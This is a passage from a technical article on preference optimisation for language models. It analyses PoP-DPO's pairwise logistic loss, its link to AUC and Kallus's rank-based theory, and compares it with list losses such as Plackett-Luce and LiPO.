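This removes position bias in the simplest case, where the log-odds of label 1 are $t+c$ and $c$ is a constant bonus for the first position. Given that exactly one of two comparisons has label 1, the odds that it is comparison $i$ rather than $j$ are $e^{t_i+c}/e^{t_j+c}=e^{t_i-t_j}$, so $c$ cancels. With a different noise distribution the cancellation isn't exact, but maximising the AUC still gives the correct ranking, because a biased link is still increasing.

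Restricting the sum to couples with opposite labels discards about half of them. With 1,000 comparisons split evenly between the labels, 250,000 of the 499,500 couples of distinct comparisons have opposite labels. Kallus considers symmetry a reasonable assumption and recommends the full sum, which he says gives "double the data for free". For many datasets, the case for symmetry is stronger than that. If annotators saw the responses in random order and the dataset stores only which one won, any order that a developer assigns later is random too. Symmetry then holds because the chance that $y$ beats $y'$ and the chance that $y'$ beats $y$ add up to 1 by definition. The position-bias link in the A, B, C example was symmetric for this reason. Restricting such data to opposite labels would discard couples without correcting anything.

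### The diagonal terms

When $i=j$, the term is $\log(1+e^{-2s_i})$, which is the DPO loss with the margin doubled, or equivalently DPO at $\beta=2$. Every other term involves two comparisons, so how much the loss falls when one margin rises depends on the other margin.

The diagonal makes up only $1/n$ of the terms in a sum over the whole dataset, so it hardly matters there, but it makes up $1/B$ of the terms in a batch of $B$ comparisons, and training uses small batches. It also pulls towards a different scale. Suppose annotators split three to one on every comparison and the policy gives every majority choice the same lead $t$. The DPO loss at $\beta=1$ is lowest at $t=\log 3\approx1.10$. For two distinct comparisons, both labels agree with the majority 9 times in 16 and both go against it once in 16. In the remaining cases the margins cancel and the loss is constant. The loss is therefore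 lowest at $2t=\log 9$, which again gives $t\approx1.10$. On the diagonal each comparison is paired with itself, so the odds are 3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, and the minimum is at $t\approx0.55$.

Mixing the two kinds of term gives a minimum at about 0.86 in batches of 4 and 1.09 in batches of 128. To the extent that this shrinkage is uniform, a developer can undo it by choosing the temperature after training. Leaving out the diagonal and dividing by $B(B-1)$ would avoid the shrinkage. A batch of one has only a diagonal term, so PoP-DPO becomes ordinary DPO at $\beta=2$.

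### How much weight each example gets

In DPO's gradient, as Rafailov and colleagues derived it, an example's weight is a function of its own margin alone: $\sigma(-s_k)$ at $\beta=1$. To find the corresponding weight in PoP-DPO, differentiate the batch loss with respect to one margin $s_k$. Each term $\log(1+e^{-(s_k+s_j)})$ has derivative $-\sigma(-(s_k+s_j))$. For $j\neq k$ it appears twice in the double sum, once as $(k,j)$ and once as $(j,k)$. The diagonal term appears once, but its derivative has a factor of 2. So

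$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PoP}}}{\partial s_k}=-\frac{2}{B}\,a_k,\qquad a_k=\frac1B\sum_{j=1}^{B}\sigma\big(-(s_k+s_j)\big),$$

and the full gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PoP}}=-\frac{2}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{B}a_k\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,k}\mid x_k)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,k}\mid x_k)\big].$$

Each example's gradient has the same direction in PoP-DPO as in DPO. Only its size changes, because PoP-DPO replaces $\sigma(-s_k)$ with an average over the batch.

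In an example batch of three comparisons with margins 2, 0.5 and −1, the policy orders the first two correctly and the last incorrectly. The table lists $\sigma(-(s_k+s_j))$ for each couple, followed by the average and DPO's weight.

| Margin of the example | Partner at 2 | Partner at 0.5 | Partner at −1 | PoP-DPO average | DPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
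| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

The misordered example loses the most weight, because its couple with the example at 2 has a positive sum. That couple already passes the ranking test, so it contributes only 0.27. For the example at 2, the effects happen to balance. Its own diagonal term has almost vanished, but its couple with the misordered example still has a weight of 0.27, because raising either margin would increase the sum. Part of the pressure to correct the misordered example therefore falls on an example that is already ordered correctly.

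The factor of 2 in front of $a_k$ makes the whole gradient larger than DPO's, but this matters little with an optimiser such as Adam, which Kallus uses, because it rescales gradients by their recent size. The relative weights matter more, but in this batch they are similar under both methods. The misordered example has 60% of the total weight under DPO and 57% under PoP-DPO.

PoP-DPO can raise a misordered example's share of the total weight even while lowering the example's own weight. In a batch with 127 margins at 3 and one at −1, the misordered example's weight drops from 0.73 under DPO to 0.13 under PoP-DPO, but its share of the total rises from 11% to 23%. This happens because the well-ordered examples mostly form couples with each other, so their margins sum to 6 and their weights fall proportionally more. An example's PoP-DPO weight therefore depends on the other examples in the batch.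 An example with margin 0.5 has a DPO weight of 0.38 in any batch, but its PoP-DPO weight is 0.11 with two partners at 3 and 0.71 with two partners at −3.

Early in training the two methods nearly coincide. At the start every margin is zero and every weight is ½, so the PoP-DPO gradient is exactly twice the DPO gradient. While margins stay small, the logistic curve is close to a straight line, and

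$$a_k\approx\frac12-\frac{s_k}{4}-\frac{\bar s}{4},$$

where $\bar s$ is the mean margin of the batch. DPO's weight is approximately $\frac12-\frac{s_k}{4}$. The only difference is a reduction that is the same for every example, so PoP-DPO starts to treat examples differently from one another only when some sums of margins are large enough for the curve to bend. A short run with a low learning rate may barely reach that point.

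### One training step and its cost

For a batch of $B$ comparisons, a training step goes as follows:

1. Run the policy on the $2B$ responses and add up the log-probabilities of the response tokens, leaving out the prompt tokens. Do the same with the reference policy, or look up values computed before training.
2. Compute the $B$ margins.
3. Form the $B\times B$ table of sums $s_i+s_j$, apply $\log(1+e^{-u})$ to each entry and take the average.
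4. Compute the gradient and update the policy.

Only the third step differs from DPO, and it doesn't involve the model. In his experiments on synthetic data, Kallus used batches of 128, for which the table has 16,384 entries (8,256 distinct, because it is symmetric). Computing them takes a negligible amount of arithmetic compared with even one pass of a language model over one response. The method also needs no new labels or extra responses, whereas some other ways of drawing more comparisons from the data need several responses to each prompt.

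### Why $B^2$ terms are not $B^2$ observations

Every comparison appears in $2B-1$ of the $B^2$ terms, so one wrong label makes all of those terms wrong. With a linear loss, the $B^2$ sums would add no information to the $B$ margins, because the average of $s_i+s_j$ over all $i$ and $j$ is exactly $2\bar s$. The logistic loss is curved, so it responds to how margins combine, but the terms still depend on only $B$ labels.

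An average over all couples of distinct observations is a U-statistic, and the theory of U-statistics gives an effective sample size. Clémençon, Bellet and Colin (2015), in *Scaling-up Empirical Risk Minimization*, use a representation due to Hoeffding. If we shuffle the $n$ observations, cut the list into $n/2$ couples that share no member, and average the loss over those couples, then averaging the results over every possible shuffle gives the U-statistic. Within any one shuffle the $n/2$ terms are independent, so the theory of ordinary averages applies to them. For bounded losses and a model class of limited complexity, the error bound shrinks like $\sqrt{\log n/n}$. With 1,000 comparisons, the effective sample size in the bound is therefore 500, although they form 499,500 couples.

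This doesn't make the extra couples useless. Clémençon and colleagues also recall that, among all unbiased estimates of the same expected loss, the U-statistic has the smallest variance. Once the margins are available, using every couple is at least as precise as using only $B/2$ separate ones. (The strict U-statistic leaves out the diagonal, so Kallus's batch average, which includes it, estimates a slightly different quantity.)

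Advice in the same literature seems to count against Kallus's procedure. Clémençon and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of terms, drawing couples at random from the whole dataset is far better than forming all couples from a small subsample. With about $n$ terms, random couples keep the rate $\sqrt{\log n/n}$, while all couples from a subsample of about $\sqrt n$ observations give only $\sqrt{\log n/\sqrt n}$. *On Medians of (Randomized) Pairwise Means* (2022) makes the same point about variance, which is of order $1/\sqrt M$ when $M$ terms come from roughly $\sqrt M$ observations. According to *Trade-offs in Large-Scale Distributed Tuplewise Estimation and Learning* (2019), stochastic gradient descent with the same number of terms also converges much faster with randomly drawn couples than with all couples from subsamples.

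But these results measure computation by the number of terms, and Clémençon and colleagues set aside the work of computing each one. In preference training, nearly all the work goes into computing the margins. A batch of 4 comparisons gives 16 terms from 8 responses. Sixteen couples drawn at random from a large dataset would involve about 32 comparisons and 64 responses, which is eight times the work for the language model. In the linear case the variance would also be eight times smaller, but a developer would get the same reduction by spending the same computation on eight times as many comparisons. For a given number of model evaluations, it is therefore sensible to form every couple in the batch.

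### Couples that gradient accumulation leaves out

Each comparison can be coupled only with others in the same batch. Kallus's synthetic experiments used 1,000 comparisons in batches of 128, so one pass through the data forms about one in eight of the possible couples. If the batches are reshuffled on each of the 100 passes, practically every couple occurs at some point.

His language-model runs, by contrast, used batches of 4 and accumulated gradients over four batches per update. Sixteen comparisons contain 120 distinct couples, but four batches of 4 form only 24 of them. The default run lasted 100 batches, so it used at most 400 of the 5,000 available comparisons and formed at most 600 of about 12.5 million possible couples. A quarter of all terms were diagonal.

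DPO's loss is a sum over single comparisons, so accumulating gradients over four batches of 4 gives the same result as one batch of 16. Developers rely on this when a large batch doesn't fit into memory. It doesn't hold for PoP-DPO, because couples split across two batches never enter the loss. Training on several processors raises the same problem if each one computes the loss on its own comparisons. Someone who processes one comparison at a time and accumulates over 16 would be running DPO at $\beta=2$, possibly without noticing.

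The same difficulty arose earlier in contrastive learning, which trains a network to give related texts similar representations. Its loss also ties examples together, because it uses the other texts in a batch as examples of unrelated ones. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Deep Contrastive Learning Batch Size under Memory Limited Setup*, measured the effect on a system that retrieves passages to answer questions. With an effective batch of 128 built up from batches of 8, a relevant passage was among the top five results for 64.3% of questions. Using the true gradient of the full batch raised this to 68.6%. These figures are for retrieval, where more contrasts are known to help, so we can't infer from them how much PoP-DPO would gain.

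Gao and colleagues' remedy is gradient caching. The network first processes the whole batch in small pieces, storing only its outputs and not the intermediate values that a gradient needs. From these outputs, the program computes the loss and its gradient with respect to each output. The network then processes each piece again, this time keeping the intermediate values, and passes the stored gradients back through its parameters. The result equals the full-batch gradient, and the extra pass added about 20% to the running time. *AFMRL* (2026) uses the technique to train multimodal models on product data with a large effective batch.

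PoP-DPO would need even less storage, because each comparison enters the loss through a single number. A first pass over all 16 comparisons gives the margins and hence the weights $a_k$. A second pass, in batches of any size, accumulates the gradient of

$$-\frac{2}{B}\sum_k a_k s_k$$

with $B=16$ and the weights held constant. This is DPO's update with different weights. If training uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, both passes must switch off the same parts, or the weights will belong to slightly different margins. On several processors, the machines would only have to exchange one number per comparison.

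A less exact option that takes less compute is to keep margins from recent batches and use them as additional partners. *A Gradient Accumulation Method for Dense Retriever under Memory Constraint* (2024) does the equivalent for retrieval with a memory bank, which can supply more contrasts than the full batch contains. Stored margins need no second pass, but they come from earlier versions of the policy and become less accurate as it changes. Kallus applied the loss directly to each batch without either method, so his language-model results are for a version of PoP-DPO in which each comparison was paired with only three others.

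## What ranking guarantees, and what the logistic surrogate gives up

Kallus proves that, under certain conditions, maximising the exact AUC finds the right policy for any increasing link. The proof does not apply to PoP-DPO, because the logistic loss reintroduces a link curve that the exact AUC does not need.

### Maximum rank correlation

Econometricians faced the same problem when they tried to infer what people value from their choices without assuming a shape for the noise. As Kallus recounts, Han proposed maximum rank correlation as a solution in 1987. It scores each observation by a weighted sum of its features and picks the weights so that observations with larger outcomes tend to have larger scores. For a yes-or-no outcome, this amounts to maximising the AUC. Sherman showed in 1993 that the error in the estimated weights shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, the usual rate for a model with a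 fixed number of parameters.

Kallus replaces the weighted sum with a policy's implied-reward lead $t$, which he calls the index. He assumes a single-index model, in which the preference probability is an unknown increasing function of $t^*$, the optimal policy's index. The prompt and the two responses affect the probability only through $t^*$. His method, RSPO (ranking semiparametric preference optimisation), picks the policy whose index has the highest AUC on the data.

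To see why the curve doesn't matter, take two comparisons whose chances of label 1 are $\eta$ and $\eta'$, with $\eta>\eta'$. The AUC depends only on couples with different labels. The first comparison has the 1 and the second the 0 with probability $\eta(1-\eta')$, and the reverse happens with probability $\eta'(1-\eta)$. The difference is

$$\eta(1-\eta')-\eta'(1-\eta)=\eta-\eta'>0,$$

so it pays to rank the first comparison higher. The best index therefore orders all comparisons by $\eta$, which is also their order by true reward lead under any increasing link.

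The same calculation shows that ranking two comparisons the wrong way round lowers the AUC by an amount proportional to $|\eta-\eta'|$, so swapping a 55% preference with a 56% one barely matters. If half the labels are 1, then by a formula in *Bipartite Ranking* (Menon and Williamson, 2016) the best possible AUC is $\tfrac12+\mathbb{E}|\eta-\eta'|$, where the average is over two independent comparisons. This is 0.931 for the A, B, C example, where even the true reward can't reach 1 because annotators are noisy.

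### One threshold or many

Manski's maximum score estimator, from 1975, is an alternative that requires even weaker assumptions. For preference data, it maximises ordinary accuracy, which depends only on the sign of the index. It still works if the noise distribution varies between comparisons, as long as the median is always zero.

The drawback is that signs carry little information about size. In the A, B, C example, any scores that put A above B and B above C agree with 83.3% of labels, whether A's lead over B is a hundred times B's lead over C or a hundredth of it. If the index is a weighted sum of a few features, the signs can still determine the weights up to scale, because many different observations constrain the same few weights. Kallus doubts that this extends to flexible classes, where a function can change shape and size without changing sign anywhere.

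Menon and Williamson express the AUC's use of many thresholds in an exact identity:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=2\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\mathrm{BACC}(\tau)\big]-\tfrac12.$$

Here $\mathrm{BACC}(\tau)$ is the balanced accuracy at threshold $\tau$, the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of label, and $\tau$ is the index of a random comparison labelled 1. Maximum score uses only the threshold $\tau = 0$. In the example, a fit that makes B's lead over C larger than A's lead over B still gets 83.3% of signs right, but its AUC falls from 0.931 to 0.846.

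Averaging over thresholds also helps with noise because it smooths the jumps in the objective. For weighted sums of features, Kallus cites Kim and Pollard's 1990 rate of $n^{-1/3}$ for maximum score and Sherman's rate of $n^{-1/2}$ for rank correlation. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many observations with maximum score, but only four times as many with rank correlation. The asymptotic variance of rank correlation is still generally larger than the minimum achievable with an unknown link. Klein and Spady reached that minimum in 1993 by estimating the link.

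DPO fits into this picture as the smooth version of maximum score. If the logistic loss replaces the step at zero, the objective becomes the DPO loss, as Kallus points out. Wills and colleagues show how much control the replacement keeps. Let $P(f)$ be the share of labels that agree with the sign of a classifier's score $f$, and let $P^*$ be the largest possible share. Then

$$P^*-P(f)\le\sqrt2\,\sqrt{\mathcal{L}(f)-\mathcal{L}^*},$$

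where $\mathcal{L}^*$ is again the lowest expected logistic loss of any classifier of pairs. PoP-DPO is related to the AUC in the same way, and a similar bound holds for it.

### From the best AUC to the best policy

Kallus's argument has four steps. First, he proves that no index has a higher AUC than $t^*$. Another index $t$ ties with it only if $t^*=m(t)$ for some nondecreasing function $m$.

A tie is not good enough, because the policy at a fixed KL budget depends on the ratios of reward gaps. In the A, B, C example, the index takes six values, the three leads and their negatives. If A leads B by more than B leads C, then A's lead over C is the largest, and all six values are in the right order. Exact AUC is therefore the same whether the ratio of A's lead over B to B's lead over C is 1.01 to 1, the true 2 to 1, or 1,000 to 1. DPO's fit, with its ratio of nearly ten, already has the highest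 possible AUC.

More responses narrow the range of possible ratios between the leads. In a further example of our own, we add responses D and E, with rewards −0.9 and −1.7, and annotators compare all ten pairs. C's lead over D (0.9) and D's lead over E (0.8) are both smaller than B's lead over C (1). B's lead over E is the sum of these three leads, 2.7, and is larger than A's lead over B. A fit that orders the leads correctly must reproduce these inequalities, so its lead of A over B is less than three times its lead of B over C. Other inequalities among the leads keep the ratio above 1.5, so a ratio of ten would now lower the AUC.

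The second step takes this to its limit. Suppose $t^*=m(t)$, and a prompt has three responses whose leads under $t$ are $u$ for the first over the second and $v$ for the second over the third. Leads add up along a chain under both indices, so

$$m(u+v)=m(u)+m(v).$$

This is Cauchy's functional equation, and the only nondecreasing functions that satisfy it on an interval are straight lines through zero. If the data contain suitable triples for every $u$ in the range of the index and every small $v$, then $t^*=a\,t$ for some number $a\ge0$. The order of the comparisons then determines the spacing of the rewards up to the unknown factor $a$, which disappears when the developer sets the temperature to meet the KL budget.

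In the third step, Kallus shows that an index with nearly the best AUC is nearly proportional to $t^*$. There are positive constants $\iota$ and $\lambda_0$ such that, whenever the AUC is within $\iota$ of the best,

$$\mathrm{AUC}(t^*)-\mathrm{AUC}(t_\theta)\;\ge\;\lambda_0\,\inf_{a\ge0}\,\|t^*-a\,t_\theta\|^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the root mean square over comparisons. An AUC shortfall of $\alpha$ therefore allows an index error of at most $\sqrt{\alpha/\lambda_0}$.

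The last step turns this into a statement about policies. Define

$$\rho(h)=\inf_{a>0}\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\inf_{b(x)}\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big(a\,h(x,y)-b(x)-h^*(x,y)\big)^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

which is the error in the implied rewards after the best choice of one overall scale and one constant per prompt. These are the two features of the reward that don't affect the policy at a fixed budget. Kallus proves that the average difference in probability between the learned policy, adjusted to the budget, and the optimal one is at most $C\rho(h_\theta)$ for some constant $C$.

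### How fast the error shrinks

With a finite dataset, the learned policy maximises the AUC of the sample, and the error depends on how many different rankings the policy class can produce. Kallus measures this by counting how many rankings are needed to approximate every ranking in the class up to a disagreement of $\epsilon$ on random couples. If the logarithm of that number grows like $\epsilon^{-p}$, then for large enough $n$ and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

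$$\rho(h_{\hat\theta})\le c\,\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}\times\begin{cases}\sqrt{v\log n/n} & \text{if } p=0,\\ n^{-1/(2+2p)} & \text{if } 0<p<1.\end{cases}$$

The case $p=0$ covers classes with a finite complexity $v$ (their VC dimension, for instance), and the rate is then the same as Sherman's apart from the logarithm. Richer classes have slower rates. Kallus gives an example in which, ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound for RSPO shrinks like $n^{-1/12}$, while the bound for a method that estimates the link shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$. Halving the RSPO bound therefore takes about 4,000 times as much data, compared with 16 times for the other method.

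It is hard to draw practical conclusions from these rates. A network with a fixed number of weights would normally fall under $p=0$, but $v$ grows with the number of weights. With $v$ at one million and 5,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{v\log n/n}$ is about 41, which is too large to constrain a policy whose probabilities lie between 0 and 1. The theorem does establish that learning without a known link is possible in principle, and that the error goes to zero for a fixed class.

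In the five-response example, annotators under the position-bias link prefer C to D 54.2% of the time and D to E 52.9% of the time. It takes roughly 12,000 labels on each pair for that difference to reach two standard errors. In a real dataset, the labels can come from many prompts, because the link is the same for all of them, but they still reveal the spacing of rewards only through small differences in noisy frequencies.

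### What the theorems assume

The policy class must contain the optimal policy, an assumption called realisability. This rules out the failure that Gopalan and colleagues described, in which a small policy class cannot express the true reward. Without realisability, RSPO would favour the policy in the class with the highest AUC. Kallus says that his theorems don't cover this case, and that this policy need not be the closest one to the optimum, because RSPO selects it for its fit to preferences.

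The data must also cover what the reference policy can produce. If the reference might generate two responses to a prompt, the chance that they are compared in the data can't be negligible relative to the chance that the reference generates both. Drawing both responses independently from the reference satisfies this condition, but taking preferred responses from one model and rejected ones from another may not. The bound on policy error also requires every response that the reference can generate to have at least some minimum probability. That minimum is extremely small for long texts, and the theorem guarantees only that a finite constant $C$ exists.

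The same link must hold for every prompt. Suppose annotators are half as consistent on coding prompts, so that a reward lead of 2 there produces the same split as a lead of 1 elsewhere. AUC is highest for an index that orders comparisons by how lopsided the split is, so the best index would treat those two leads as equal and halve every lead on coding prompts. Under a shared KL budget, the policy would then change too little on coding prompts. DPO makes the same error because it infers rewards from the log-odds, so ranking has no advantage over it here.

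A dataset with one labelled pair per prompt can meet the requirement of rich triples. The process that produced the data only needs to have been able to present any of the three pairs, and they need not all be labelled for a single prompt. The set of leads still has to be rich, and no finite list of responses to a single prompt can achieve this, so the variety has to come from many prompts.

Kallus adds a margin condition and regularity conditions to get rates. Under the margin condition, if any function of $t_\theta$ comes close to reproducing $t^*$, then a straight-line function of $t_\theta$ must come fairly close too. This is a quantitative version of identification, and a developer can't check it without knowing $t^*$. The regularity conditions require $t^*$ to have a density on an interval and the link to have a slope bounded away from zero and infinity. The position-bias link satisfies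 the slope condition, but its slope is only about 0.01 at a lead of zero, compared with 0.5 at a lead of 1.5. Where the link is that flat, even relatively large changes in a small lead hardly alter the preference probability, so $\lambda_0$ is likely to be small and the guarantee correspondingly weak.

### The logistic surrogate has DPO's target

Kallus warns against reading his theorem for exact AUC as a theorem about PoP-DPO. The logistic surrogate's optimum is easy to find if we allow any function $t$ of a prompt and two responses, and ignore for now that a policy must supply it. For a couple with label probabilities $\eta$ and $\eta'$, the expected loss from differing labels is

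$$\eta(1-\eta')\log\big(1+e^{-(t-t')}\big)+\eta'(1-\eta)\log\big(1+e^{t-t'}\big).$$

This has the same form as the DPO loss on one pair, with $t-t'$ in place of the score. It is lowest when $t-t'$ equals the log of the ratio of the two weights:

$$t-t'=\log\frac{\eta(1-\eta')}{\eta'(1-\eta)}=\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}-\log\frac{\eta'}{1-\eta'}.$$

Setting $t=\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}+c$, with the same constant $c$ for every comparison, satisfies this for all couples. Swapping the two responses in a comparison reverses the sign of both $t$ and the log-odds, so $c$ must be zero. With a symmetric link, the sum over all couples has the same expected value as the sum over couples with differing labels. PoP-DPO therefore has the same unrestricted target as DPO, the preference log-odds.

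For many losses, no single function minimises the expected loss on every couple at once. Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, show this for the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-u)$. The expected hinge loss on each couple is smallest when the two scores differ by exactly 1, but three observations can't all differ from one another by 1. Minimising the loss over all couples can therefore give two observations equal scores when their label probabilities differ, so it doesn't always maximise the AUC. Gao and Zhou prove that minimising a pairwise loss does maximise the AUC if the loss is convex, differentiable and non-increasing with a negative slope at zero. The logistic loss meets these conditions, as do the exponential and squared hinge losses that Kallus mentions as alternatives. Switching to the exponential loss would change little, since its target is half the log-odds.

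By Menon and Williamson's general results, an index maximises the exact AUC if some non-decreasing curve converts it into the preference probability, but it minimises the pairwise logistic loss only if that curve is the logistic function, up to a constant shift.

### A bound that need not shrink

Kallus suggests a way to connect PoP-DPO to his theorems. Let $\varepsilon$ be the amount by which a policy's expected pairwise logistic loss exceeds the minimum over all functions. Gao and Zhou prove that the AUC shortfall is then at most $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. If that is below $\iota$, the third step of Kallus's argument gives

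$$\inf_{a\ge0}\|t^*-a\,t_\theta\|\;\le\;\sqrt{2/\lambda_0}\;\varepsilon^{1/4}.$$

The bound on the index error scales with the fourth root of the excess loss, so halving the bound requires cutting the excess loss by a factor of 16. Kallus calls this rate a conservative worst case and notes that the exponent improves if few comparisons are close.

Kallus cites Agarwal (2012), *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses*, for the link between logistic loss and AUC. But Agarwal's bounds apply to losses on single examples, which here are single comparisons, so they cover ordinary DPO. A model that can represent the log-odds learns them by minimising the DPO loss, and sorting comparisons by their log-odds gives the best AUC. PoP-DPO leads such a model to the same ranking, so the calibration theory gives no reason to prefer it to DPO.

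The following argument is this reference's own. The chain of bounds is useful only if $\varepsilon$ can approach zero, and $\varepsilon$ is measured from the minimum over all functions, which only the log-odds attain. A policy's leads must add up, so that its lead for A over C equals its lead for A over B plus its lead for B over C. Under a non-logistic link the log-odds generally don't add up, as the triangle condition of Wills and colleagues shows. So $\varepsilon$ generally has a positive lower bound, which neither more data nor a larger network removes. Realisability doesn't help, because it guarantees that the class contains $t^*$, while the surrogate's target is a nonlinear function of $t^*$. The two coincide, up to scale, only when the link is logistic, and in that case DPO was already correct.

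A bound that fails to shrink doesn't prove that the policy is wrong. In the A, B, C example with equally common pairs, minimising the PoP-DPO loss over the three scores, with unlimited data and negligible diagonal terms, gives gaps of about 3.3 and 0.41, a ratio of about 8 to 1. DPO's ratio is nearly 10 to 1, and the true ratio is 2 to 1. The excess loss $\varepsilon$ is 0.013, so the bound allows an AUC shortfall of up to 0.23, but the actual shortfall is zero because the first gap is larger than the second. With a uniform reference and a KL budget of 0.2, the optimal policy has an average reward of 2.131, PoP-DPO's has 2.120 and DPO's has 2.118. DPO therefore loses little reward in this example, and PoP-DPO recovers a small part of that loss.

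In a less favourable case, the surrogate ranks comparisons incorrectly. With the same link but a reward of 1.4 for B, the true gaps are 1.6 between A and B and 1.4 between B and C. Comparisons of B with C make up only 10% of the data, and the other two pairs split the rest evenly. Annotators prefer A to B 79.9% of the time and B to C 70.1% of the time. PoP-DPO fits gaps of 1.77 and 1.95, which wrongly makes the gap between B and C the larger one, and its AUC is 0.929 when the best possible is 0.937. This happens because the log-odds for A over C are 6.69, far more than the 2.23 that the log-odds for the two smaller gaps add up to. The fit therefore enlarges both smaller gaps, and it enlarges the one between B and C more because fewer comparisons constrain it. DPO makes the same error, with gaps of 1.60 and 1.73, though their ratio is slightly closer to the truth than PoP-DPO's. Both methods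 could have fitted the true reward, since the three scores are free and the data unlimited, and maximising the exact AUC would have ruled out both fits.

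## Other ways to draw more comparisons from the data

PoP-DPO builds its extra terms from comparisons that annotators have already made. Most other methods collect several responses to each prompt, so one prompt supplies many comparisons, and a few contrast responses to different prompts. Nearly all of them keep the logistic curve. However, several responses to one prompt provide a way to check whether the curve fits, which isolated pairs do not.

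### All pairs among several responses

Four responses to a prompt form six pairs. If an annotator ranks the four from best to worst, the developer can infer all six labels, and the annotator reads the prompt only once. Training also takes less compute, because the model evaluates four responses instead of the twelve in six separate pairs. The model can also process the shared prompt once instead of repeating it for each response. *Preference Packing* (Cho, 2026) used this method on ordinary two-response data and cut training time by 20 to 22% at an unchanged batch size.

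Write $r_i=\beta h(x,y_i)$ for the reward that the policy implies for response $i$. The usual loss applies DPO's logistic curve to every pair in which $i$ ranks above $j$:

$$\sum_{i\succ j}\log\big(1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}\big).$$

Ranking four responses gives six pairwise labels, but these carry less information than six separate judgements because labels from a ranking are always consistent with one another. Four responses can be ranked in 24 ways, while six separate judgements have 64 possible outcomes.

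### Whole rankings and the Plackett-Luce model

A loss can also treat the ranking as a single event. The Plackett-Luce model describes it as a series of choices: the annotator picks the best response, then the best of those left, each time with probability proportional to $e^{r}$. For three responses,

$$P(A\succ B\succ C)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}}\cdot\frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}},$$

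and the loss is the negative logarithm of this product. With only A and B there is a single choice, with probability $e^{r_A}/(e^{r_A}+e^{r_B})=\sigma(r_A-r_B)$, which is Bradley-Terry.

The two models also give the same probabilities for pairs inside a longer ranking. With rewards of 3, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, the order ABC has probability $0.844\times0.731=0.617$. The other orders that put A above C are ACB (0.227) and BAC (0.109). The three probabilities sum to 0.953, which is $\sigma(3)$, the pairwise probability that A is preferred to C.

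A Plackett-Luce loss uses more of the data but extends the logistic assumption to it. The model arises when each response receives one independent Gumbel shock, the same noise that produces Bradley-Terry, but it is stricter than Bradley-Terry because it also fixes the probability of every complete order. The all-pairs loss also makes the logistic assumption. In the A, B, C example with the position-bias link, it is DPO with the three pairs equally common, so it distorts the reward gaps in the same way, though it avoids the larger distortions that come from leaving out a pair.

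Some list losses replace the ranking with a target probability for each response. In *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) train the probabilities $e^{r_i}/\sum_j e^{r_j}$ to match a target that mixes preferences on criteria such as helpfulness and honesty. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 63.26% with Llama 3-8B Instruct, against 58.44% for DPO, and 61.49% with Qwen2 7B Instruct, against 60.52%. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the model learned preferences. The target also hides any failure of the logistic assumption, because $\log\frac{p_A}{p_B}+\log\frac{p_B}{p_C}=\log\frac{p_A}{p_C}$ for any three positive probabilities. Inconsistent judgements of three responses therefore become consistent before training starts.

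### LiPO's comparison of list losses

In *LiPO*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) compared these losses on Reddit summaries and the helpfulness part of the Anthropic data. They sampled eight responses to each prompt from a fine-tuned T5 model with 770 million parameters. An 11-billion-parameter model, trained on human preference pairs, then estimated the probability that each response would beat each of the others. A response's label $\psi_i$ is its average win probability, so the labels are a model's extrapolation from human judgements.

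Their own loss, LiPO-λ, multiplies each pair's logistic term by

$$\big|2^{\psi_i}-2^{\psi_j}\big|\cdot\left|\frac1{\log(1+\tau_i)}-\frac1{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|,$$

where $\tau_i$ is the position at which the policy currently ranks response $i$. The first factor restores information about the size of a preference. Liu, Qin and colleagues illustrate this with two lists of three responses. The labels are 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 in the first list but 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 in the second, and ordinary ranking losses treat the two alike. If the policy ranks both lists in the same order, LiPO-λ gives the best-against-worst pair about 50 times more weight in the first list. The second factor favours pairs near the top of the policy's ranking.

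The table gives win rates against the dataset's reference responses, according to the 11-billion-parameter labelling model and to PaLM 2, a separate language model.

| Loss on lists of eight | Summaries, labelling model | Summaries, PaLM 2 | Dialogue, labelling model | Dialogue, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, equal weight | 88.5% | 67.1% | 91.1% | 44.8% |
| Plackett-Luce | 88.3% | 67.1% | 90.6% | 43.3% |
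| LiPO-λ | 90.6% | 68.3% | 92.6% | 47.9% |

The PaLM 2 columns are better evidence than the labelling model's, because the labelling model was judging policies trained on its own labels. On summaries, the PaLM 2 difference between LiPO-λ and equal weighting is within the confidence intervals. Human raters saw a clearer difference, choosing the LiPO-λ summary as best in 40% of cases, against 19% for equal weighting and 16% for Plackett-Luce. On dialogue, the shares were 27%, 20% and 20%, respectively.

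Another test directly used human rankings of three responses to each prompt, from the OpenAssistant dataset. LiPO-λ won 27.1% of comparisons and equal weighting won 25.5%, a difference of only two or three of the 155 validation prompts.

How the pairs are weighted therefore seems to matter more than whether the loss treats them separately or as one ranking. These results don't test the logistic link, though. In the main experiments the response with the higher $\psi$ always wins, so no list contains an opposing label, and each logistic term keeps falling as the gap grows. The final gaps depend on the pair weights and on when training stops, and they don't estimate preference log-odds.

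### Partial orders

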